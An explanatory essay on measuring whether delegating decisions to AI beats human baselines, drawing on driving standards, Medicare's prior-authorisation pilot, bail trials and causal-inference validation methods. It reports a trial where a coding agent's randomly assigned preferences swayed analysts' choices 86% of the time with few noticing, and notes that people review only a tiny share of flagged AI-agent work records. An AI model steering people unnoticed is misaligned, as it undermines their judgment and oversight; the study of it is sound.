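Waymo's reference driver is called NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". It represents a sober driver who is looking at the danger when it develops. No real driver is always in that state, so NIEON is a higher standard than the average driver.

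UN Regulation No. 157, an international standard for approving cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, uses a model of a "competent and careful" driver to separate crashes an automated system should prevent from those it could not reasonably avoid. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and another 0.6 seconds to reach a deceleration of 0.774 g. At 60 km/h, the car would travel about 19 metres before braking and need about 42 metres in total to stop, so the driver could stop for a stationary obstacle 50 metres ahead but not for one 30 metres ahead.

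| Human comparison | Which people it represents | What it means if the AI does better |
|---|---|---|
| Local crash rate | Everyone who drives there, in whatever state | Replacing typical driving reduces crashes |
| Claims for recent models | People with newer cars | The benefit is not just from better vehicles |
| NIEON | An ordinary person who is sober and watching | The AI beats people at their most attentive |
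| UN Regulation No. 157 | A careful driver with fixed reaction times | The AI meets a legal minimum in the situations tested |

An AI can pass one of these tests and fail another. If an attentive driver would have avoided 60 of 100 crashes and the AI would have avoided 50, the AI is better than the drivers who crashed but worse than an attentive driver.

The choice of situations matters as much as the choice of driver. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its AI in place of the people involved. The AI avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the set included only situations in which people had crashed, the test could reveal human mistakes that the AI would correct, but not crashes that it would cause on trips people complete safely. Crash rates from real driving reflect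 both the crashes the AI avoids and those it causes.

### Before and after in public services

Public bodies sometimes judge an AI by comparing results from before and after they introduced it. This is also a comparison with a historical population, and it can go wrong in three ways.

- **Drift.** Human performance may have been changing anyway. The human benchmark in Waymo's September 2025 data files dates from 2022. If people had become 10% safer since then, a reduction of 82% would really be 80%. Where the AI's effect is small, the same drift could reverse the verdict. People may also gain or lose skill once an AI takes over part of their work.
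- **Changed case mix.** The cases may be different. If police start arresting fewer people for minor offences, the defendants who reach court will be riskier, and a new bail algorithm will look worse than the judges who came before it.
- **Simultaneous reforms.** A court may adopt an AI in the same year as a new bail law or a system of text-message reminders. All of them affect how many people miss court.

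Places that did not adopt the AI can help with all three, provided that the same changes happened there. The usual method is difference-in-differences:

effect = (change where the AI arrived) − (change where it did not).

Suppose missed court dates fall from 12 to 9 per 100 releases in a court that delegates its bail decisions to an AI, and from 11 to 10 in neighbouring courts that do not. The estimated effect is −3 − (−1) = −2 missed dates per 100 releases. The courts can start with different rates, but the method assumes that both rates would have changed by the same amount without the AI. An evaluator can check whether the rates moved together in earlier years, but this can't rule out the effect of a reform that happened only in the court with the AI.

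If no single place has followed a similar path, an evaluator can combine several. A synthetic control is an average of untreated places, weighted to match the treated place's past. For example, if one state had 100 procedures per 10,000 patients and two others had 80 and 130, weighting those two at 60% and 40% also gives 100. The evaluator would choose weights that match over many months, since a match on one number is easy to find. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, the evaluator repeats the calculation for each untreated state as if it had adopted the AI.

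### Medicare's prior-authorisation pilot

A large current example comes from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. On 1 January 2026, its traditional branch began requiring advance approval for 41 types of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), is due to last six years. Doctors in traditional Medicare had rarely needed such approval before.

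Private contractors review the requests under rules set by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which Hanson describes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. CMS invited the contractors to use AI, but a human clinician must review every denial. The contractors' pay depends on requests that do not lead to a paid claim, and they lose their payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

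AI may assess a request, but it is not supposed to refuse treatment by itself. The safeguard applies only to denials, so contractors could let software approve requests alone. Those approvals would be delegated decisions, while a person who may have seen the AI's assessment makes any denials. The patient's doctor still decides whether to make a request.

Neprash and Barnett used electronic health records from 2024 to mid-2026 to compare the states in Medicare's prior-authorization pilot with the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than trends elsewhere would predict, and that use of the other targeted services was nearly 20% lower.

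An invented example shows why the comparison states matter. Suppose the pilot states gave 100 injections per 10,000 patients before the pilot and 89 afterwards, while injections elsewhere rose by 5%. If the pilot states had followed the same trend, they would have reached 105, so 89 is a fall of about 15%. A before-and-after comparison would put the fall at 11%.

Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes it less likely that something else was reducing medical care in those six states. Levin-Scherz also notes that the data were not limited to Medicare patients, so the effect on people in the pilot could be much larger. If people in the pilot received 40% of the injections and nobody else's treatment changed, a 15% fall overall would mean a fall of about 38% among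 them.

The choice of states and the timing of the announcement make the exact figure less certain. According to Levin-Scherz, the six states had chronically high rates of these procedures. If rates there were already falling towards the national average, the comparison would count part of that decline as an effect of the pilot. CMS announced the pilot in June 2025, as Yaver (2026) notes in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden*, so some doctors may have brought treatments forward to avoid the new rules. The fall was largest in the first three months and smaller in the next three. This pattern would fit some patients having their injections early or waiting for approval, but it would also fit doctors and contractors getting used to the system.

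### What would measure harm

Fewer treatments could mean less waste or more untreated pain. Neprash says that the study cannot yet tell which.

The pilot has drawn many complaints. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients described it as "horrendous". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for CMS's records and obtained about 1,000 pages. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) summarises them as showing widespread delays, denials and reports of patient harm. Hanson reports that CMS itself wrote to four of the six contractors between January and March about backlogs, missing paperwork or patterns of denials.

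These records are good evidence that the pilot ran badly in its first months and that some patients may have suffered for it. They can't show whether patients were worse off on balance, because people who wait in pain for an injection have a reason to complain, while those who avoid an unnecessary operation may never know it. In June, Democratic lawmakers asked CMS for more data (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

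A study that followed only patients whose requests were denied would miss much of any harm there is. Barnett, one of the study's authors, thinks doctors may be adapting rapidly to the new system, and if a doctor stops asking for approval, there is no denial to record. A better comparison would include everyone in traditional Medicare with a condition that the targeted services treat, such as chronic back pain, whether or not anyone requested approval. Researchers could then compare changes in pain, mobility, emergency visits, opioid use and later surgery in the pilot states with those elsewhere.

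Such a study would have to be large. Suppose that 1,000 of every 10,000 patients with back pain would normally receive an injection and the pilot prevents 150 of those injections. If 30 of the 150 patients go to an emergency department as a result, the rate for the whole group rises by only 0.3 percentage points. If about 10% of patients would make such a visit anyway, a difference-in-differences estimate with 10,000 patients in each group and period would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. With 500,000, the standard error would be under 0.1 points, but differences between states would add uncertainty because the pilot includes only six states.

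Even that study would measure the harm or benefit of the whole programme. Most of these treatments need no advance approval in the comparison states, so the difference includes the effects of the paperwork, the delays and the way CMS pays contractors, as well as the effect of the AI. Human reviewers under the same rules might have reduced injections by just as much. To measure the AI's effect, CMS would need comparable requests that people reviewed without it, under the same rules and payment terms.

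## Keeping a randomised human comparison after AI takes over

Choosing at random which cases people decide is the surest way to separate an AI's effect from everything else that changed at the same time. For example, the managers of Medicare's pilot could send a random tenth of requests to clinicians who review them without AI. The two groups would then differ only by chance, and any later change in the law or in the mix of patients would affect both.

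### What a human holdout reveals

In a human holdout, people still decide a random share of cases after AI takes over the rest. The difference in average outcomes between the two groups estimates the effect of delegation. This method doesn't require a model of human decisions, and it includes the effect of people's private information, because they still meet the defendant or the patient.

A holdout is more informative if the AI also runs silently on the holdout cases, without anyone seeing its answer. The court then knows both decisions on those cases and can work out the outcomes that selective labels hide. Take the thousand bail cases again, and suppose that the AI decides another thousand that differ only by chance:

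- In the holdout, judges and the AI agree on releasing 640 people, of whom 64 miss court.
- In the other group, the AI releases 730 people, of whom 73 miss court.

The 730 should include about 640 people whom judges would also have released, and about 64 of these should miss court. The other 90, whom only the AI would release, therefore account for the remaining 9 missed dates. Records from before delegation could show only that somewhere between 0 and 90 of those 90 people would miss court.

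The estimated difference of 9 per thousand cases is imprecise in small samples. Its standard error is about 11 per thousand with 1,000 cases in each group and falls to about 1 per thousand with 100,000 in each.

Human review of an AI's work is no substitute for a randomised human comparison. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how AI companies are handing over parts of their research to AI agents. At Anthropic, monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Those 50 are unusual cases, and the reviewers see what the AI did before forming a view. To learn what its researchers would have decided, the company would have to give them a random sample of decisions to make without showing them the agents' proposals.

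### How many cases the comparison needs

A common rule of thumb for two equal groups is

cases per group ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²,

where p is the usual rate of bad outcomes and d is the difference the evaluator wants to detect. With this many cases, a true difference of that size has about an 80% chance of being statistically significant at the 5% level. To detect a 2-point difference when 10% of cases normally go wrong, each group needs 16 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0004 = 3,600 cases.

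The groups don't have to be the same size. If people decide only 5% of cases, about 1,900 human decisions are enough, because the AI's group is so large that chance hardly affects its average. But the evaluator then has to wait for about 38,000 cases in total, instead of the 7,200 needed with equal groups.

Much of this effort goes on cases where the AI and the person agree. Instead, both can decide every case, with a coin toss choosing between their decisions only when they differ. If they differ on 15% of cases, a 2-point overall difference amounts to 2 ÷ 0.15 = 13.3 points among those cases. If 20% of these disagreements normally go wrong, each group needs 16 × 0.16 ÷ 0.133², or about 145 cases. To find 290 disagreements, people must decide about 1,930 cases.

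| Design | Human decisions | Total cases |
|---|---|---|
| People decide half the cases | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| People decide 5% of cases | 1,900 | 38,000 |
| People decide every case, and a coin settles disagreements | 1,930 | 1,930 |

Randomising disagreements gives the quickest answer, but it saves the organisation no human work while it runs. It therefore suits a trial before the handover better than permanent monitoring. If people made the first decision on only 5% of cases, the trial would take as long as the 5% holdout.

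Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of cases needed. In the bail example, the AI prevents six missed court dates per thousand cases, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. Detecting this with a holdout split into equal groups would take about 32,000 cases in each group. Randomising only the cases where the human and the AI disagree would take about 1,800 such cases, and finding them would require 12,000 human decisions.

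### Randomising advice in Dane County

Where the law requires a person to make the final decision, an organisation can instead randomise whether that person sees the AI's advice. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this for 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County. A judge chose between cash bail and release without a deposit, and saw the risk tool's recommendation in a random half of cases. They counted two kinds of mistake: requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed a new offence if released, and releasing someone who did commit one.

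Because of selective labels, we can't tell whether any single bail decision was unnecessary, but randomisation still lets us measure how advice changes the number of unnecessary ones. Both groups contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Suppose that, per thousand cases, the judge releases 500 of these people without advice and 520 with it. Advice must then have reduced the number of unnecessary bail decisions by 20, however many such people there are in total.

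In the actual trial, advice made the judge agree with the tool more often but did not significantly change either kind of mistake.

The trial cannot give an exact figure for the tool deciding alone, because the tool never decided alone. When it would have released someone but the judge imposed cash bail, the outcome of release is unknown, so the comparison produces a range. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the range is at most twice as wide as the share of cases in which only the tool would release. In the thousand bail cases that share is 9%, or 90 cases, and the range runs from 60 fewer errors to 120 more, a width of 180. Randomising advice can narrow the range, because if advice persuades the judge to release more people, researchers can learn from their behaviour about similar people in the group without advice.

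Relying on the tool alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's decisions did. This held across the whole range of estimates, even after allowing for chance. Neither was clearly better at avoiding releases followed by a new offence.

The overall comparison depends on how bad each mistake is. The judge does better than the tool if an unnecessary bail decision is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new offence. Below that ratio, the result is inconclusive. The data did not favour the tool at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that replacing the judge would worsen decisions, but someone who thinks a new crime is worse than unnecessary bail can't draw that conclusion from the overall result.

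The researchers also looked for cases in which the judge should follow the tool. They required the tool to do better than the judge even under the worst assumption about missing outcomes. The tool met this standard only for defendants with fairly high scores for missing court and reoffending, plus a warning flag for violence. Following the tool for these defendants would prevent at least an estimated four mistakes per thousand cases.

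That rule almost always favours harsh overrides. When the tool is more lenient than the judge, the worst-case assumption is that everyone the judge refused to release would have reoffended, so the tool can hardly ever pass. A court that used this rule to choose what to delegate would mostly let the AI impose bail, even if its best overrides were releases.

These results cover about 40% of the cases in the full trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. They also tested a language model, Llama 3, and it too imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. This is weak evidence about current models, because Llama 3 dates from 2024 and received only the inputs the tool uses.

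### Phased rollouts and confidence cut-offs

If an organisation cannot randomise individual cases, it can randomise the order in which its offices adopt the AI. A state with 20 courts might switch two of them each month. Evaluators can then compare courts that have switched with courts still waiting, which removes the effect of changes that affect every court equally. But an estimate from 20 courts is much less certain than one from thousands of individually randomised cases, and the comparison ends once every court has switched. Leaving the last two courts without AI would let it continue, though those two may not resemble the other 18.

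Many AI systems hand some cases back to people, usually those the AI is least sure about. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) explains what an evaluator can learn from this arrangement. Such a system scores each case by how much it needs a person, and people decide every case above a threshold.

The evaluator can also run the AI on the cases that people receive and see which was right. This works only where someone can later check the answer whichever decision took effect, as with labelled images or posts but not with loans. In a dataset of online posts, people were right 29.5 percentage points more often than the AI on the 10% of posts that were hardest for the AI. Giving those posts to people raised overall accuracy by only about 3 points, because they were a tenth of the total. The benefit can also differ by group. In a set of chest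 X-rays, giving people a fifth of the cases raised accuracy on those cases by about 26 points for male patients, while the gain for female patients was smaller and not statistically significant.

To judge delegation, however, the evaluator needs to know how people would have done on the cases the AI kept. There are no human decisions on those. The records can help only near the threshold, where cases just above and just below it should be almost alike:

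effect of a human decision at the threshold = accuracy just above it − accuracy just below it.

Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that nothing else about the cases changes suddenly at the threshold. That assumption failed in Kentucky's bail reform, where the label changed from "moderate risk" to "high risk" at the same score as the recommendation changed. A simple comparison would have mixed the effects of the two, so Albright measured how much the jump at that score changed after the recommendations began.

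Palomba and colleagues found mostly non-significant effects at the threshold on real datasets. The test sets were small, and because the researchers ran hundreds of tests, they counted a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.000075. Their results therefore don't show that people and AI were equally good at the threshold.

Even a precise estimate would cover only borderline cases. If an AI keeps every case in which it is at least 80% confident, the estimate compares people with the AI at around 80% confidence but not at 99%, where most delegated cases may be. The organisation could vary the threshold at random from case to case. This would create a human holdout weighted towards harder cases but including some the AI is confident about.

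| Design | What it measures | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Human holdout | Average effect of delegation | Needs many cases |
| Random advice | Effect of advice | Gives only a range for AI alone |
| Random settlement of disagreements | Effect of AI overrides | People must decide every case first |
| Phased rollout | Effect while the rollout lasts | Few offices, and no comparison afterwards |
| Confidence cut-off | Effect on borderline cases | Leaves out the cases the AI is surest about |

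### When people in the human group are no longer unaided

All these designs depend on what the people in the human group do, and working near an AI can change that, greatly so if they use the AI while deciding. In October 2026, Anthropic published a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, in which 50 professional analysts used an AI coding agent to evaluate a farm-advice programme. They had to make four choices about method and then recommend expanding or ending the programme. One choice was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or relative to costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

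For each decision, a coin flip secretly determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the four choices about method, the analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed than when it agreed. The effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance.

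Although 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, only 15% mentioned the agent. An organisation therefore can't remove the AI's influence from its records by asking staff when they relied on it.

The agent's help may also have improved the work. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. An evaluator who used the assisted analysts as the human baseline would greatly overrate how well people work alone.

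The 86% figure probably overstates AI's influence in many workplaces, because the agent was doing much of the work and the analysts had little reason to resist when neither option was wrong. The trial was also small, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

A much larger experiment, reported in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), found hardly any influence across 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, but applicants given the higher of their two scores were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted. The officers saw one number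 beside essays and letters, while the analysts worked with an agent that argued its case for about an hour. The AI is therefore most likely to influence the human group where it takes part in the work itself.

AI can influence people without giving them new information. Albright looked at Kentucky defendants with minor charges and no risk factors, whom any judge could see were low-risk. Lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points once the tool recommended leniency, which supports Albright's explanation that recommendations protect judges from blame. After a handover, judges in a holdout would lose that protection and might fear extra criticism if they released someone the AI would have jailed. To avoid this, they might try to guess the AI's decision and copy it.

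Access to AI also affects whether people decide at all. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants faced difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People who could see or request the advice almost stopped declining to answer, and they were right about a third as often as people without it. Rewards for accuracy reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Loan officers with access to AI might similarly stop asking for more documents or referring doubtful applications to a colleague. A baseline that records only approvals and refusals would miss this change.

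Hiding the advice on some cases may not be enough if the same people see it on others. In Dane County, the same judge saw the tool's recommendation in about half of the cases and decided the rest without it, and could have learned what the tool tends to recommend. If so, the judge's unaided decisions would have moved towards the tool's recommendations, and the trial would understate both the effect of the advice and how much the unaided judge disagrees with the tool.

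### Loss of skill

People may also become worse at decisions they no longer practise. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI that points out possible growths.

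Before doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 procedures done without it, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This is a before-and-after comparison, so differences in patients or season could explain some of the fall. Doctors may also have used the AI for the patients they thought most likely to have growths, which would leave patients less likely to have them for unaided procedures. The result also does not apply to everyone who works with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports better independent results among trainees who had learned with AI, although the study included only six doctors.

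If the Polish result does reflect lost skill, that loss could change whether an AI is judged better or worse than doctors. An AI-run service that found adenomas in 25% of patients would look 2.6 percentage points better than a holdout of doctors at 22.4%, but 3.4 points worse than the same doctors before the AI arrived. The holdout figure is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to switch the AI off now, but a hospital asking whether it was right to adopt the AI also needs the earlier figure.

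### Protecting the human group

The simplest way to keep human decision-makers in practice is to give the holdout cases to a small, dedicated group. Suppose a court has 20 judges and 20,000 cases a year, and reserves 5% of the cases for people. If all 20 judges share those 1,000 cases, each hears about one a week and gets out of practice. If one judge hears them all, that judge stays in practice, but the baseline reflects one person's habits, which could determine the result in a court as divided as Harris County's. A reasonable compromise would be for four judges to hear 250 cases each and spend the rest of their time on similar work without AI.

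To stop judges from learning the AI's habits, the court could assign whole judges to work with or without it, instead of assigning cases. This requires more data, because one judge's decisions resemble each other. The number of cases has to be multiplied by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of cases per judge and ρ measures how alike outcomes are among one judge's cases, beyond what chance would produce. With 100 cases per judge and a ρ of just 0.02, the multiplier is about 3. The 3,600 cases per group become about 10,700, spread over 107 judges, which is more than most courts have.

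When people and AI work on the same case, the organisation can record the person's decision before showing them the AI's. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's researchers suggest a similar approach, in which the agent asks for the user's view first or presents the best arguments for both sides. As with shadow decisions, people may put less effort into a first decision when they know it is not final.

The organisation also has to keep the human group from using other AI tools, which is hard when anyone can consult a chatbot on a phone. This would be a mistake in offices where the AI is replacing staff who already use such tools. To compare full automation with both assisted and unaided loan officers, a bank needs three groups, with about 3,600 cases in each to detect a 2-percentage-point difference between any two.

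To detect a loss of skill, an evaluator can have the holdout judges decide a fixed set of old cases before the handover and again each year. Because the cases stay the same, a fall in accuracy can't be due to a change in the kind of defendant. By the earlier rule of thumb, detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,000 test decisions each time, or somewhat fewer if the same judges repeat the same cases. However, judges may remember some of the cases, and a test on paper can't show whether they have become worse at noticing things in the courtroom.

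None of this helps with people who join later. A judge appointed five years after the handover may never have decided a bail case without AI, even in training. The first year or two of a holdout therefore provides the best evidence about the people the AI replaced, and the organisation should give humans their largest share of cases during that period.

### Whether a holdout is fair

In a holdout, chance decides whether a person or an AI rules on someone's case. When nobody knows which is better, neither group is at a known disadvantage, and the information protects everyone who comes later. Suppose the AI's bad-outcome rate is 2 percentage points lower than the judges' in the court with 20,000 cases a year. A 5% holdout then leads to about 20 extra bad outcomes a year. If the AI's rate is instead 2 points higher, delegating the other 19,000 cases leads to about 380 extra bad outcomes a year.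 A holdout would probably reveal this within two years, but without one, it might continue unnoticed.

That argument weakens as evidence builds up. Waymo's taxis have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, so randomly assigning some passengers to human drivers would knowingly expose them to more danger for little new information. In such a case, evaluators will have to rely on crash records instead. Defendants also have less choice than taxi passengers, since they can't take their case to another court if they object to the experiment.

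Lee and colleagues faced a related problem in college admissions, where they considered it unacceptable to show officers a deliberately unfavourable score because this would knowingly disadvantage some applicants. They instead randomised between two equally accurate models, so neither score was known to be worse. A court could apply the same principle by limiting the experiment to defendants for whom it has no good evidence that either the judge or the AI decides better. The experiment would then provide no evidence about the defendants it excluded.

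Randomising disagreements is harder to defend than a holdout, because a judge has already considered the case. A coin toss could jail someone whom the judge had just decided to release. When the outcome being measured is missed court dates, the court can avoid this by always following the judge's decision to release, and tossing a coin only when the AI would release someone the judge would jail. In the thousand bail cases, the 60 people whom only the judges would release all go free, as do about 45 of the 90 whom only the AI would release. The court learns how both groups behave, and nobody goes to jail because of the experiment. If 10% of the 45 miss court, their release results in four or five missed dates.

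Once the AI has a good record, the court can shrink the holdout, but a smaller holdout is less likely to reveal a problem. If people decide 1% of 20,000 cases a year, a year's data would reliably reveal a problem only if the AI's bad-outcome rate were about 6 percentage points higher than theirs. When the court replaces the model or the law changes, the earlier result may no longer apply, and the court would need to enlarge the holdout again.

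## Testing whether a baseline gives the right answer

A human holdout measures the effect of delegation directly. An organisation without one has to rely on an estimate, but it can test its estimation method on a question whose answer it already knows. If the method gets that question wrong, the organisation has little reason to trust the method's estimates for defendants who were never released.

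### Hiding outcomes that are already known

The easiest test uses outcomes already on file. The evaluator hides some of them, runs the method without them, and compares its answer with the hidden outcomes.

The test's difficulty depends on which outcomes the evaluator hides. If the evaluator hides a random tenth, almost any method will pass, because the hidden cases resemble the rest. For a harder test, the evaluator can choose which outcomes to hide based on a recorded fact, then delete that fact so that it acts like private information. Suppose a court recorded whether a relative came to each hearing. It released 400 people with a relative present, 10% of whom missed court, and 100 without one, 40% of whom missed court. The evaluator hides the outcomes of the 100 and deletes the column about relatives. A method that relies on similar-looking defendants will then predict that 10 of the 100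 missed court, when 40 did.

If a court assigns cases at random, researchers can test a baseline on the people whom a lenient judge releases but a strict judge would jail. In the earlier example of two judges, a model fitted only to the people the strict judge released would predict about 24 missed court dates among the lenient judge's 200 extra releases, but the actual number was 42. No test of this kind can cover people whom every judge jails, because the court has no outcomes to compare with the predictions.

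Evaluators can test off-policy methods in a similar way if an organisation has run two decision rules side by side. The Open Bandit Dataset, for example, comes from a fashion retailer that used two rules for choosing which products to show on its website. Researchers can use one rule's records to estimate how often visitors would click under the other, then compare the estimate with the actual click rate. But the retailer knew the probability of each choice, and evaluators don't know this for judges' decisions, so a method that works on the retailer's data could still fail on judges' decisions.

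### LaLonde's test

A stricter test is to compare an estimate with the result of a randomised trial of the same question. The best-known example is a 1986 study by the economist Robert LaLonde. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) revisits that study with modern techniques.

The National Supported Work programme gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training, and chose at random who received it. Among the men LaLonde studied, the trial showed that training raised 1978 earnings by about $886. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with men from two national surveys, as a researcher without a trial would have to. The standard methods of the time gave widely varying estimates, many large and negative.

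One problem was that the men in the surveys were very different from the trainees. In 1975, their earnings averaged about $14,000 in one survey and $19,000 in the other, compared with $3,000 for the trainees. In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba studied a subset of the trainees with an extra year of earnings on record, and compared them only with similar men from the surveys. Their estimates were close to the trial's result of $1,794 for this subset.

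Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with nine methods that adjust for differences between the groups.

| Survey used for comparison | Trial's answer | Estimates from the nine methods |
|---|---|---|
| First survey, everyone | $1,794 | All positive, several of them close |
| First survey, comparable men only | $1,911 | Similar to one another and to the trial |
| Second survey, everyone | $1,794 | From $4 to $2,420 |
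| Second survey, comparable men only | $306 | Similar to one another, but all negative |

*The trial's answer changes because some trainees had no comparable men in the survey and had to be left out.*

Restricting the data to comparable men made the methods give similar estimates. With the second survey, however, those estimates showed a loss where the trial showed a small gain, though they were too imprecise to rule out the trial's figure. An evaluator therefore can't assume an answer is right just because several methods give it, since all of them may lack the same private information.

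An estimate that is right on average can also be wrong about individuals. In the trial data, the estimated effect for different kinds of trainee ranged from a loss of $236 to a gain of $3,817. Using everyone in the first survey, one method came close to the trial's average but estimated a range from a loss of $5,667 to a gain of $7,102. An organisation that used such estimates to choose which cases to delegate could choose badly even if its overall estimate was correct.

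### Emulating drug trials

Medicine provides many more comparisons. In the RCT-DUPLICATE project, researchers tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using insurance claims from patients whose doctors had chosen their treatment. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, a follow-up by Heyard and colleagues, explains that the researchers selected trials whose treatments, entry rules and main outcomes they could measure in claims data. The correlation between the estimated effects and the trials' results was 0.82. It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate most closely, although they made that comparison after seeing the results.

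Agreement is weaker across a wider range of studies. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, reviewed 106 pairs of emulations and trials, including those from RCT-DUPLICATE. The emulations' estimates showed almost no bias on average, but their correlation with the trials' results was only 0.58. In 21% of pairs, the two results differed by more than chance would normally explain. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an analysis of 29 earlier reviews, also found little average difference but large disagreements in many individual comparisons. An organisation delegating one kind of decision has only one estimate, so it can't rely on errors averaging out across many.

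Studies using routine records agreed with trials more often when they imitated the trial closely. Wang and colleagues classed 62 pairs of studies and trials as close imitations. These compared similar treatments, measured the outcome well and avoided features that routine records capture poorly, such as treatment that began in hospital or took a long time to work. The two results agreed to within chance in 87% of these pairs, compared with 68% of the other 44. Differences between the patients may also matter. Two studies that did badly used records in which 98.8% of patients were men, compared with 66% in the trials they imitated.

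For a delegated decision, the equivalent would be to compare the AI and people on the same kinds of case, with the same options and the same way of recording outcomes. But this would not guarantee a good estimate. The review's best statistical model, which used features like these, explained only about 10% of the variation in how far the estimates were from the trial results.

The review may also make these methods look better than they are, because every trial result was public before the researchers tried to reproduce it. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis by Hemkens and colleagues of 16 comparisons in which the study of routine records came before the trial. Those studies markedly overestimated the benefits of treatment, but they were also generally less carefully designed, so we can't tell how much difference knowing the trial results made. To avoid this problem, an evaluator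 testing a human baseline should fix the method and record its estimate before looking at any holdout results.

### Looking for effects where there can be none

Without a trial, an evaluator can still check whether a method produces an impossible effect. LaLonde's data allow this test because the training began after 1975 and could not have changed earnings that year. Imbens and Xu estimated its "effect" on 1975 earnings and got a figure near zero from the trial data, but a large loss with every method when they took the comparison group from either survey.

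The methods failed this test even with the first survey, where several had come close to the right answer for 1978. A researcher without the trial could not have known that those estimates were accurate and would have had good reason to doubt them.

A court could run a similar check by pretending that it delegated its decisions a year earlier than it did. Suppose the court estimates that the AI prevents six missed court dates per thousand cases. If the same method also shows five fewer missed dates per thousand after the pretend handover, when judges were still making every decision, most of the apparent benefit probably has another cause.

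Finding no false effect is only reassuring if the test could have detected one. With a few hundred cases, the estimate for the pretend handover might be zero, give or take 30 missed dates per thousand, which would hide a bias much larger than the benefit in question. Imbens and Xu give a more convincing example from a study of lottery players, with six years of earnings from before the players won. Those earnings gave the researchers good information for matching people and a strong test of whether the matching had worked.

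### Forecasting people's decisions

A baseline also has to predict human decisions accurately. To test this, an evaluator can record a forecast for each new case, have people decide the case without seeing the forecast or the AI's answer, and then compare their decisions with the forecasts. Recording the forecasts first stops the evaluator from adjusting the model to fit the decisions.

The forecast should include how often people will disagree with the AI. If the model correctly predicts a rate of 150 disagreements in 1,000 cases, the actual count will usually fall between about 128 and 172. If people disagree on 200 cases, the baseline is missing some of the AI's overrides.

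A model can predict the right number of disagreements but the wrong cases. In the bail example, the 150 disagreements involve 60 people whom only the judges would release and 90 whom only the AI would. A model that swapped those two numbers would still get the total right, but it would be wrong about which of the two is more lenient. The evaluator should therefore check each kind of disagreement separately, and check whether people disagree most often in the cases where the model predicts they will.

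### Rerunning a software agent

After a software agent makes a decision, an evaluator can sometimes reset its environment and run the other decision to see what would have happened. A court that has released a defendant can't go back and jail the same person instead.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, did this in a simulated online shop where AI agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. They collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed at its task and usually failed again when it retried. A second AI model read each failed run, picked one step and proposed a different action. The software restored the shop to its exact state before that step and carried out the new action, and the original agent then continued by itself. Because the agent does not always behave the same way, the researchers repeated this five times. They calculated

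effect of the new action = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action.

To get the second term, the researchers reset the shop to the same point and repeated the agent's own action, also five times. They needed this term because an agent may succeed on another attempt without help. When they restarted runs from random steps without changing the action, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Counting every successful rerun as a repair would have credited the second model with some successes that didn't depend on it.

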